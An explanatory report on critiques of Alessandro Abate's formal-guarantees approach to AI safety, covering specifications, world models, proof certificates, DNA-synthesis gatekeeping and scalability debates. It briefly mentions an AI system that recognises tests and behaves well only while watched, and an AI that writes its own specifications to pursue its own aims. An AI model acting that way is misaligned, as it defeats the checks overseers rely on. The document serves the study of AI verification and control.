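# Criticisms of Alessandro Abate's Formal-Guarantees Approach to AI Safety

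## What Abate proposes and who objects

Alessandro Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at the University of Oxford. He works in formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Testing checks some of a system's possible runs, whereas a proof covers every run that a mathematical description of the system allows. In 2024 Abate co-signed "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a position paper that proposes extending such proofs to advanced AI systems. Critics doubt that anyone can write safety down as a formula, or prove much about a large learned system. They also point out that a proof about a model of the world may guarantee little about the world itself.

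### An engineer's route to AI safety

The University of Oxford's *Professor Alessandro Abate* profile lists cars, energy and space as fields where he applies his methods. He leads the Oxford Control and Verification group, OXCAV, which works on stochastic hybrid systems. These are models that combine chance with continuous quantities, such as a temperature, and discrete switches, such as a heater going on or off. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made him a fellow for this work. A conference paper on it that he co-wrote in 2006, well before the method was applied to AI safety, won a "test of time" award in 2024.

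Much of the work concerns cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems that software controls, such as vehicles or power grids. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) writes that an engineer may know some parts of such a system from first principles and others only roughly, while an AI module is a black box known only from its recorded inputs and outputs. He wants the analysis of the whole system to cover all of these parts. He also wants to produce controllers, the rules that pick an action in each state, together with a proof that they meet the requirement.

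Abate explains his motive in a short statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Alessandro Abate* page. He starts from aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure, where engineers already assure safety routinely. He argues that AI systems now raise the same need, first in single machines such as self-driving cars and soon in groups of machines that deal with people. The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, had asked why he cares about "AI existential safety". He calls it "admittedly perhaps draconian" to think of existential risks at present, but adds that engineers ought to be aware of how far AI may yet develop. The research he presents as relevant is on safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and the result comes with a certificate. He does not claim in the statement that a proof could contain a superintelligent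 machine.

### Specification, world model, verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is the 2024 paper's name for a family of approaches in which a proof shows that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The specification states mathematically which behaviour is required or forbidden. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings change over time, including the effects of each AI output. A procedure called the verifier checks whether the specification holds in the world model. The AI's outputs must pass this check before they can affect the world.

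Nora Ammann, another signatory, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A guarantee might be that the temperature of some subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during its operation. The 15°C limit is the specification. The world model would describe how the temperature responds to the controller and to everything else that affects it, and the verifier would derive the 1% bound from that model. A guarantee in this sense can allow some chance of failure, provided that chance is quantified.

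Developers now rely mainly on testing, in which they and outside testers look for unsafe behaviour and then patch what they find. Ammann objects that nobody can test all possible inputs or all the settings in which people will later use a system. The 2024 paper adds that someone trying to break a system's safeguards may be better than the testers at finding the dangerous input, and that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Society already demands stronger evidence for aircraft and nuclear power stations than a record of passed tests, and Ammann would require the same of AI developers once their systems cross some threshold of risk or capability.

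### How a certificate bounds a probability

Abate's own research mostly supplies tools for the verifier. The central one is the certificate, a function on the system's states whose checkable properties prove that the specification holds. Abate introduces the idea with the classical case, the Lyapunov function of control theory, which is like an energy that is lowest at the resting point and falls along every nearby path. If an engineer can find such a function, it proves that the system must come to rest, without anyone having to follow the individual paths.

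Systems with chance in them call for a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. A gambler's purse in a fair or unfavourable game behaves like this. Suppose that a function W on the states

- is never negative,
- does not rise in expectation from one step to the next, and
- is at least 1 on every unsafe state.

Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of W at the start:

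P(the system ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ W(x(0)).

The proof stops each run when it first enters an unsafe state. W still does not rise in expectation, so after any number of steps its average over all runs is at most W(x(0)). W is at least 1 in the runs that have become unsafe and at least 0 in the others, so the share of runs that have become unsafe is also at most W(x(0)). Because this bound holds after any number of steps, it holds for the whole future. If W starts at 0.01, at most 1% of runs ever become unsafe. Abate lists "maximal inequalities", the family of results that includes this one, as the basis of proof rules for probabilistic safety.

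The inequality gives an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may be far lower. The limit may also be useless, since the constant function W = 1 meets all three conditions but gives a limit of 100%. The main task is therefore to find a W that starts low. Abate does this by training a neural network to propose a W and using a solver to search for states where it violates the conditions.

The conditions also show where a guarantee can fail to protect the machine. The specification has to define which states are unsafe, and the world model has to supply the expected next value of W. The verifier then has to confirm the conditions over the entire state space, the set of all configurations that the modelled system can be in. If the specification or the world model is wrong, the machine is unprotected even though the theorem is still true.

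### A system small enough to check by hand

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate the method on a system whose state is a single number x, an example they take over from an earlier paper of Abate's. It starts at x(0) = 100 and obeys

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t),

where the noise w(t) takes a fresh random value between −0.1 and 0.1 at every step, all values being equally likely. The factor 0.5 is the controller's choice. The specification requires x to settle between −1 and 1 for good, without first falling below −1. One may picture a machine that has to bring a large deviation down to almost nothing and must not overshoot on the way.

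Arithmetic shows that the requirement holds with probability 1. Without noise, x would halve at each step, going from 100 to 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.125, 1.5625 and 0.78125. The noise adds or removes at most 0.1 per step, and each later step halves the effect of earlier noise, so the total shift in x is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which stays below 0.2. After t steps, x is therefore within 0.2 of 100/2^t.

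So x never drops below −0.2, and therefore never below −1. For any noise within the limits, x is still above 1.36 after six steps, so it has not settled, but it is below 0.99 after seven. It then stays between −1 and 1, because half of any number in that range lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and noise of at most 0.1 leaves the next value between −0.6 and 0.6.

Under this specification, the system must reach something as well as avoid something, so its certificate has to meet a stricter condition than the inequality above. Until the system has settled, W must fall in expectation by at least some fixed amount at each step, and afterwards it must not rise. W cannot go below zero, so it cannot keep falling like that, and the system therefore settles with probability 1. Abate and colleagues obtain W from the value function of reinforcement learning, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with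 later rewards counting for less. If the system earns a reward of 1 for each step after it has settled, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, W is about 6.79 at the start, 5.85 after one step and 0 on settling. The first fall, about 0.94, is the smallest.

For a system this simple, the certificate adds nothing to the halving argument. It is useful when nobody can solve the equations, because the conditions on W concern only one step at a time. The noise limit of 0.1 is an assumption of the model, and the proof doesn't show that a real machine stays within it.

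### The critics and the co-authors who answer them

Ammann regards two critiques as the most substantive. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He thinks they will at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods, and that the most important threats are too complex to model at all. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library that he estimates about a million developers use, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He stresses that he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he objects to over-claiming. He says that even a small AI model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show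 that the model matches reality.

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich makes a shorter objection in a comment that Ammann quotes. He argues that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would require modellers to measure their own ignorance perfectly.

The written replies to critics come from Abate's co-authors. Ammann's post is the most systematic. Steve Omohundro has replied at length to both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. Joar Skalse, who presented the 2024 paper on the discussion forum LessWrong, has the closest professional ties to Abate. The two wrote a paper on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour), which OXCAV reports won an outstanding paper award at a major AI conference in 2023.

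Omohundro's replies need to be read with care because he co-wrote two papers, one more ambitious than the other. In 2023 he and the physicist Max Tegmark published "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that matches human experts at any task.) They imagine a world in which DNA synthesis machines and drones do not operate without a proof of safety, and they present proof as the only hope of a guaranteed solution to controlling AGI. Abate did not co-write that paper, but he did co-write the 2024 one, which also discusses DNA synthesis. It calls for a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound, which is still a great deal to ask of present-day biology.

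Several readers complained that Dickson conflates the two papers. He wrote that advocates of guaranteed safe AI mostly believe in proofs of a 0% failure rate, citing a passage from Tegmark and Omohundro. Agustín Martinez Sune called the description inaccurate and unfair to the 2024 paper, which aims for a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure. Another commenter found the criticism of the 2023 paper fairly reasonable, if uncharitable, but said Dickson then treated the later proposal as essentially the same without engaging with it.

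Dickson conceded that the proposals differ in strength but did not think it mattered much. He argued that only near-certainty is of interest when an adversary will exploit any gap, since a DNA synthesiser that produces a weapon 1% of the time is not reassuring. This is fair for catastrophic misuse. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one close to 100%, which is doubtful. A coarser model that still includes everything the real system can do tends to produce a higher bound on risk, but the bound remains valid, so a weaker guarantee can use a less detailed model. That model must still leave out nothing dangerous, and Dickson's doubt still applies to this requirement.

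The critics target Abate's joint papers and the school of thought behind them, to which he belongs. An online survey of AI safety research lists him under *Guaranteed-Safe AI* with Tegmark, Omohundro and Skalse. Yet the claims in his own papers are narrower than anything Dickson attacks. They have the form "this specification holds on this model", and the specifications are much more like "settle between −1 and 1" than "do no harm to humans". The objection that nobody can formalise harm therefore applies to the paper he co-signed but hardly to his own research. However, the gap between model and world affects every certificate he has published, and so does the problem of scale, where Abate himself writes of an "acute need for scalable solutions".

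In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also objected that advocates speak of well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, but of rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when discussing importance. He allowed that the two claims often come from different people. He had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and been offered co-authorship. His objection has some basis, since the argument in the paper's abstract is that the approach is necessary and the main alternatives inadequate, while Ammann recommends combining it with current methods. Abate's individual statements are almost entirely about feasibility, and his link to the larger claim is his co-authorship of the paper.

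No comment under Ammann's post bears Abate's name. The participant in the debate with the closest link to him is Martinez Sune, who co-wrote the 2026 paper with Abate and is listed as a research associate on the University of Oxford's *Agustin Martinez Sune* page. But Martinez Sune spent a fellowship in London in 2024, the year of Dickson's essay, and may not yet have worked with Abate when he objected to the essay. Ammann says explicitly that her post does not represent the views of all the co-authors, so her answers show how one signatory defends the 2024 paper and cannot be taken as Abate's.

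## Writing down what counts as safe

### A formula over labels

A certificate proves that a system meets a specification, so somebody has to write the specification first. In his recent work Abate uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds over time. Abate and colleagues tried out their certificates in a simulated maze of 20 by 20 cells with a slippery floor. When the agent tries to move in some direction, it goes that way with probability 2/3 and slips to either side with probability 1/6 each. One of the specifications is

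F b ∧ G ¬h,

where F means "eventually", ∧ "and", G "always" and ¬ "not". The agent has to reach zone b at some point and must never enter a cell with the label h, a "hole". Other specifications require it to keep returning to zones a and b, or to settle in zone e for good, again without ever entering a hole.

The method turns the formula into a three-state automaton that records whether the agent still has to reach b, has reached it, or has entered a hole. The verifier checks the certificate's conditions for each reachable combination of cell and automaton state. One controller passed, and a separate model-checking program confirmed that it meets the specification with probability 1. The verifier correctly rejected another controller, which meets the specification with a probability of only about 45%.

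The formula is exact, but it doesn't define a hole. A labelling function identifies the holes by assigning each cell the letters that apply to it. Abate and colleagues designed the maze, so they knew where the holes were. The proof would work the same way if h stood for an overheated reactor or a misled voter, provided someone could identify the states that deserve the label.

In an engineered system, someone can often write down what counts as safe, as with Ammann's 15°C limit. For broader notions of safety, critics expect an intent-specification gap, a difference between what people mean by "unsafe" and what the formula and its labels exclude. A system could then cause harm despite a valid proof that it meets its specification.

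### Harms that nobody can label

Dickson's clearest case is misinformation. To prove that a chatbot's answers will never misinform anyone, a developer would have to model the minds of the people who see them. The developer cannot tell who those people will be, because a user may post an answer on social media, put it into a political speech or email it to a stranger. Misinformation is also hard to define. A true statement or an authentic photograph can mislead out of context, so the same answer would need the label h in some contexts but not in others.

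Abate's co-authors Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) acknowledge much of this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where they consider a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop doing so once a powerful system optimises against it. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

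A commenter under Dickson's essay, a strong supporter of proof-carrying code, gave an example that does not depend on vague words. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof about its own behaviour. Such a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and may one day cover everything the program is meant to do. But to prove that the program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in a stranger's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests, programmers would have to either forbid it to affect anything outside itself, which would leave it with little use, or know every way the rest of the world can break.

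The label "the server has crashed" is clear, but the programmers lack a world model that connects requests to crashes. They would need the same knowledge to write a specification about the requests alone. This example is therefore harder to get around than misinformation, because philosophical work on the meaning of "harm" would not help.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Dickson objected to the 2024 paper's call for a proven bound on the risk of harmful use. He argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. A 2022 simulation he cited, perhaps the most advanced of its time, covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification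 is Overrated*, described the gap as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", though he was criticizing the 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann answers by changing what has to be proved. Predicting how often a patient will cough would indeed take an impossible amount of measurement and computation, but she argues that guaranteeing a virus cannot infect a human requires only checking every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, one models a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres to see whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone.

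The logic is sound for viruses because infection requires entry, so proving that entry is impossible also proves that infection is impossible, without simulating a body. But the test also rejects harmless sequences. Ammann accepts that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that a test for binding to human cell proteins would flag many useful drugs. She therefore adds a stage in which laboratories stockpile antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein and refuse synthesis only when no antibody can be found. She says this is beyond present capabilities.

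The test also misses some dangers. A toxin can injure people without any virus entering a cell, and the specification in the 2024 paper includes sequences that could be used to produce toxic chemicals. Dickson also mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. That sequence need not code for a protein that helps it enter a cell. Ammann's narrower specification therefore answers Dickson's claim that one must simulate whole bodies, but only for infection by viruses. A machine that passed her test would make nothing that can enter a human cell by itself, but it could still be unsafe.

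Omohundro suggests another solution in a comment under Ammann's post. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that no AI can make the machine produce anything else. Their 2023 paper seems more ambitious, since it requires AI design tools to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Still, the list turns a question of biology into one of access control, which is much closer to what formal verification already does. The proof would not catch the board's mistakes about which sequences are safe, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board to review it.

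Dalrymple and colleagues mention a modest version of the proposal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, as one of their easier near-term tasks. This version is the most defensible because biologists can list known pathogens, but it offers no protection against new ones, the kind Dickson fears.

### What a reward function cannot express

In theoretical work, Abate and Skalse have studied the difficulty of stating goals. Many AI researchers state a goal as a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state. They then score a controller by its value function at the start. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which tasks a single such function can express. They treat a task as a ranking of all possible controllers from worse to better. They argue that the reward must rank imperfect controllers correctly as well as identify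 the best one, because training rarely finds it in a complex environment.

One of their results concerns the instruction "do as well as possible on one score, but first bring another score up to a minimum". Take a delivery robot with a safety score J₁, a delivery score J₂ and a safety floor c. Below the floor, a controller with a higher J₁ ranks higher. Among controllers that meet the floor, the one with the higher J₂ ranks higher. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function produces this ranking, except in three degenerate cases:

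- the two scores always rank controllers in the same way,
- no controller gets above the floor, or
- every controller meets it.

The proof starts from a more general theorem. If any single reward can reproduce a ranking built from several scores, then so can a weighted sum of the underlying rewards, which here gives the score w₁J₁ + w₂J₂. The task ranks two controllers below the floor equally if they are equally safe, even if they make different numbers of deliveries, so w₂ must be zero. It also ranks two controllers above the floor equally if they deliver equally well, even if they differ in safety, so w₁ must be zero. With both weights at zero, every controller gets the same score.

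This result partly answers the objection. It is an argument against the common practice of folding safety into a single reward, where enough deliveries can always outweigh some danger. It favours a separate safety specification that the system must meet whatever else it achieves, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite the work to support the claim that specifications can express more than rewards typically can. But the theorem only shows how to combine a given safety score with other aims, and the critics doubt that anybody can define safety.

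Another result in the same paper is less favorable to Abate's approach. The instruction "always be *able* to return to the start", a natural one to give a safe machine, concerns what the agent could do, whereas a reward depends on what it does. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for each particular environment but that no single reward works in all of them. They note that linear temporal logic, the notation used in the maze example, cannot state such instructions either, because its formulas describe only what happens.

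The problem is limited, since other logics can express many statements about possibility. Guaranteed safe AI also requires a world model, so an engineer could in principle compute the states from which there is no way back and label them h. Skalse and Abate regard this as contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unknown environments, but that matters less for a method that already depends on a model.

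### Learning the goal from behaviour

If people cannot write down what they want, a machine might infer it from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this, but it has to assume how behaviour reflects preferences, usually that people act optimally or almost optimally. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in this assumption are harmless, given unlimited data. An error is harmless exactly when the person's real behaviour is what the assumed model would predict for a reward equivalent to their true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they rank all controllers the same way.

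One common model assumes that a person picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the long-run value of the action and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Doubling every reward doubles every Q, so a person with β = 2 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 whose rewards are twice as large. A program that wrongly assumes β = 1 for the first person will infer doubled rewards. This mistake is harmless, because the doubled rewards rank all controllers in the same order as the true ones. But if someone smokes out of habit while wishing to stop, a program that treats the behaviour as nearly optimal will infer a preference for smoking, and no further data of the same kind will correct it.

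Skalse and Abate write that a model of human behaviour with no such errors will never be realistic, "except possibly" in narrow domains. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they give conditions for how much error a wide class of behavioural models can tolerate. The size of the difference between two rewards matters here, since a slightly wrong goal is better than a reversed one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites STARC, a general framework by Skalse, Abate and four colleagues for quantifying differences between reward functions. Such a measure can be used to compare two candidate goals, but not to determine which one people really hold.

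This part of Abate's work strengthens the objection by showing that a machine can't simply learn the specification by watching people. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point, citing these papers among others, and add that even infinite data usually fit several possible rewards. They conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can reliably provide specifications.

### Forbidden regions, audits and help from AI

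Ammann's main reply is that guaranteed safe AI needs a list of regions the system must not enter, chosen for the setting, rather than a formula for human values, and that a separate requirement covers performance. She calls this a reach-avoid problem, and Abate's "reach b and never enter h" has the same form. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system may be easier to specify than its parts. For example, an engineer can require that a car not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise one in a camera image.

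Goodhart's law still applies to forbidden regions. A strong optimiser gains nothing by staying further from the boundary than it must, and it will work near the boundary if it can do its task better there. It is then likely to end up in any dangerous state that the engineers forgot to label. The reply is convincing where engineers know which measurable states are dangerous, as they often do for temperatures, voltages and distances.

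To deal with omissions from a specification, Ammann relies partly on openness. Outsiders can inspect a written specification and object to it, whereas it is unclear how the written principles that some companies train chatbots on affect the chatbots' behaviour. She does not claim that openness solves the problem. Auditors would probably notice that a test for cell entry leaves out toxins, because toxins are a known danger, but they would not notice an undiscovered bug in a stranger's server.

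She also wants AI to search for gaps in a draft specification by producing surprising consequences or cases it handles badly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI generate situations in which two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one they meant. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with theorem proving, but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification, which he considered the hardest parts. The suggestion about disagreements is still sensible, because people often recognise a bad outcome they would not have thought to list. Ammann would keep humans in charge of the final text, because an AI that wrote the specification alone could introduce errors or pursue aims of its own.

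Ammann and the 2024 paper both point out that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap. But those approaches are seldom presented as guarantees, and a reader is likely to take "guaranteed safe" to mean more than that the system stays out of the regions listed as unsafe.

### Where the method fits, and whether that is enough

Ammann considers the method best suited to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She thinks it fits poorly where much depends on what individuals do, unless their actions average out over a large number of people. She also concedes that it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". Dickson's misinformation case therefore stands.

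The 2024 paper's examples range more widely and include a household robot that must let no harm come to humans and a medical agent that must diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. The paper states these requirements in ordinary English without formalising them. Abate's own specifications fit Ammann's list of domains far better than they fit these examples.

One objection to restricting the method in this way is that it leaves out the systems people worry about. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software wherever it works better, but he does not expect hand-specified programs to beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. Some tasks will remain for general AI, and somebody must still deal with their risks. He also thinks it is futile to confine AI to answering questions without taking actions, because a user can ask it for the best next action, have it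 write that action as commands for a robot, and repeat the request in a loop.

Omohundro replies that the approach does not require giving up machine learning. A neural network can run any computation, as long as it supplies a proof with its answer and a simple checker, which he calls a gatekeeper, blocks any answer whose proof fails. This refutes the claim that explicit software must outperform learned models, at least for designs that keep the learned model. The gatekeeper does not help with tasks that have no specification, because it has nothing to check the answer against. Another commenter under Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI were limited to tasks that can be verified, but nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

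Ammann answers that many narrow applications, all produced by the same workflow, could together cover a wide range of uses. Securing power, water and transport would also reduce the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do with a general system elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers can reuse a specification and a verification method, so each new AI system would cost less to check than the last. These are good reasons to build verified systems for infrastructure, but they do not give a company a reason to keep a profitable general model behind a gatekeeper.

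Omohundro nearly agrees with his critic on this point. He thinks the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate, but he fears that small models running on phones may soon be capable of harm. Whether verified systems prevail would then depend on who can be made to use them, because the option of proving a system safe does not constrain developers who don't seek a proof.

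## Finding a proof for a large or learned system

A developer who has a specification and a model still has to find a proof. Abate has worked on two ways to find one. The older way replaces the system with a simpler, finite one that a computer can search completely. The newer way trains a neural network to serve as the certificate.

### Cutting the state space into cells

A temperature or a speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can visit every state of a system with such a variable. In formal abstraction, an engineer divides the state space into cells, treats each cell as a single state and calculates the probabilities of moving from one cell to another. A model checker, a program that examines every state of a finite model, then tests whether the model meets the specification.

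Abate stresses that a proven bound limits how far the finite model can differ from the original. The engineer tightens the specification to allow for that difference. Suppose the requirement permits a 1% risk of failure, and the risks in the two models differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the model checker finds a risk of at most 0.6% in the finite model, the original meets the requirement. If the check fails, the engineer can try again with smaller cells.

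Smaller cells need more memory. At 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 100² = 10^4 cells and six give 100^6 = 10^12. At one byte per cell, the first grid takes up 10 kilobytes and the second a terabyte, before the program has stored any probabilities of moving between cells. Halving every interval in the six-variable system multiplies the number of cells by 64.

Computer scientists call this state-space explosion, and Abate describes scalability as an "onerous crux" of the method. He writes that the best algorithms build either a small abstraction slowly or a very large one quickly. He has also tried learning the abstract model from samples, but he recommends abstraction only where it suits the problem.

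### Guessing a certificate and checking it

A certificate needs no grid, because its conditions apply to a function on the states and a solver can reason about the formula for that function. The difficulty is then to find the function. Abate's group uses a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

- A learner trains a small neural network to meet the certificate's conditions at a finite sample of states.
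- An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied, searches the whole region for a state where the conditions fail.
- If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. If the solver establishes that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

One can follow the loop by hand in a system with two variables. Let x and y be a machine's deviations from its resting point, and let each step replace x with 0.5x + y and y with 0.5y. A Lyapunov function V has to fall at every step until the machine is at rest. Suppose the learner has sampled only the states (1, 0) and (1, −1) and proposes V = x² + y². This falls from 1 to 0.25 at the first state and from 2 to 0.5 at the second. But the solver finds the state (0, 1), from which the machine moves to (1, 0.5) and V rises from 1 to 1.25.

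With this state added, the learner proposes V = x² + 4y². The fall in one step is now

V(now) − V(next) = 0.75x² − xy + 2y² = (0.5x − y)² + 0.5x² + y².

A sum of squares like this is positive everywhere except at the resting point, so no counterexample exists and the proof is complete.

The guarantee comes entirely from the solver's check. A poor learner can slow the search but cannot produce a false proof, which is the best argument for letting an AI system propose certificates. The loop may run forever, either because the network is too simple to express a certificate or because the learner keeps failing to find one.

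### What the benchmarks show

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) tested *Fossil 2.0*, a software tool built on this loop. They ran it ten times on each of 17 systems, of which 16 had two or three state variables and one had eight. The certificate networks had 2 to 16 neurons per layer, and the controllers it designed had a single hidden layer of fewer than ten neurons. The tool succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs on the smaller systems and in 70% on the one with eight variables, where a successful run took about two minutes on average. The certificate for that system used only linear units, so it was about the simplest function a network can represent.

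The slowest successful run took 312 seconds, on a system with only three variables, while the fastest run on the same task took 1.3 seconds. The difference came from the random starting point of the training. Learning took at most 0.04 seconds in any of these runs and the solver took nearly all the time, so faster training would have helped very little.

These figures are three years old, but Abate's more recent papers mostly extend the kinds of specification he can handle and not the size of the system. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use polynomials instead of neural networks and compute upper and lower limits on the probability that a specification holds. All their test specifications concern a single number x. In one test x is a gambler's fortune, which rises by 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise falls by 1. For a gambler who starts with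 10, the true chance of ruin is (49/51)^10, or about 0.670. A polynomial of higher degree gives a better lower limit but takes longer to find:

| Degree of the polynomial | Proved range for the chance of ruin | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.380 to 0.671 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.545 to 0.671 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 0.601 to 0.671 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 0.621 to 0.671 | 88.2 |

The upper bound is close to the true value because it comes from an exponential function, which has the same shape as the exact answer. Choosing a suitable type of function can matter more than computing time, but nobody knows in advance which type will suit an unfamiliar system.

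The maze in the May 2026 paper has 20 by 20 cells, few enough for Abate and colleagues to compute the value function exactly. They write that existing ways of finding supermartingale certificates do not scale well to large or continuous state spaces, and they leave experiments on continuous spaces to future work. They hope that reinforcement learning can supply a candidate certificate, which would then only need to be checked. But a learned value function will contain errors, and they say it is an open question how to find and correct the ones that invalidate a certificate.

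A search can also fail because no certificate of the chosen type exists. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), with Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, give the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler bets $1 at a time on a coin that is fair while the gambler is out of debt and slightly biased against them while they are in debt. Every gambler ends up in debt for good with probability 1, but the expected time until a gambler with money first falls into debt is infinite. Earlier certificates had to fall by a fixed amount at each step, which would make that expected time finite, so none can exist here.

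The new proof rules close this gap for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such a system meets a specification of this kind with probability 1, a certificate exists. The paper leaves open how to find that certificate automatically and whether the result extends to continuous states.

### Billions of weights

Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size holds for the 2023 benchmarks, where no network has more than about 200 weights. A model with two billion weights is ten million times larger. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he adds that verifiers who treat floating-point numbers as real numbers reach conclusions that are "completely irrelevant". Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the computer rounds after each operation. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, whereas exact arithmetic gives 1.

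Edwards and colleagues prove their results over the real numbers, so this objection applies to their controllers too. But an engineer can calculate the worst rounding error in a controller with fewer than ten neurons and treat it as a little extra noise. In the earlier halving example, the settled state stays within 0.6 of zero and the specification allows 1, so an error of a billionth makes no difference. "Completely irrelevant" is therefore too strong for a small controller with a safety margin. In a model with billions of weights, rounding errors pass through billions of operations, and a worst-case bound on them could easily exceed any margin.

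How much the objection matters depends on what the verifier has to check. To prove that a chatbot never produces a certain kind of answer, whatever the input, the verifier would have to reason about the chatbot's weights. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this is infeasible for any property of interest. His example of a provable property is that the probabilities the model assigns to the next piece of text lie between 0 and 1, which has no bearing on whether the text is safe.

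Abate mostly verifies a small controller together with its surroundings. Such a controller needs few neurons because it responds to a few measured quantities. The difficulty for the solver comes more from the number of variables in the surroundings and the equations that connect them than from the controller's weights. A national power grid has far more than eight variables, so scale is still a serious problem, but for a different reason from the one Hatfield-Dodds gives.

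The 2024 framework also allows a verifier to check a single proposed output. A very large model might propose how much power each station should generate tomorrow, and the verifier would test that schedule against a model of the grid. The objection about weights doesn't apply here, because the verifier never examines the neural network that produced the schedule. The verifier still has to finish before the schedule is due, and the operator needs a safe fallback for days when it finds no proof. A detailed grid model may also be too large for the solver. If the output is a long program or a new controller, its size matters as well.

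### Cheaper proofs and the harder work of modelling

In 2024 Dickson predicted that major help from AI with this work would come long after the first serious dangers, if it came at all. He reasoned that an artificial general intelligence would at first only match human experts, who had already put millions of hours into modelling physics and biology without getting near what guaranteed safe AI needs. Major help, he thought, would therefore have to come from superintelligence.

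AI systems now produce large machine-checked proofs, so doubts about their ability to write proofs are out of date. This doesn't refute Dickson's argument, which was mainly about models and specifications.

On modelling, Ammann, a leading supporter of the approach, largely agrees with Dickson about where the difficulty lies. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's thesis from May 2026, she writes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She wants tools that let people and AI write models together, but she presents them as a goal. One team in the programme, which works on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 industry professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, a kind of work that a faster prover does not shorten.

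Dickson's view of modelling therefore still looks sound for biology and society. His forecast that useful help will come only with superintelligence is harder to defend for software, where much of the model is the code itself and the work of writing proofs has been a main obstacle.

### ARIA changes its plans

That programme is the largest practical test of these ideas that this report describes. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it, with a budget of £59 million according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, ran it at first, and Ammann has since succeeded him, so the reasons given for its changes come from supporters of the approach.

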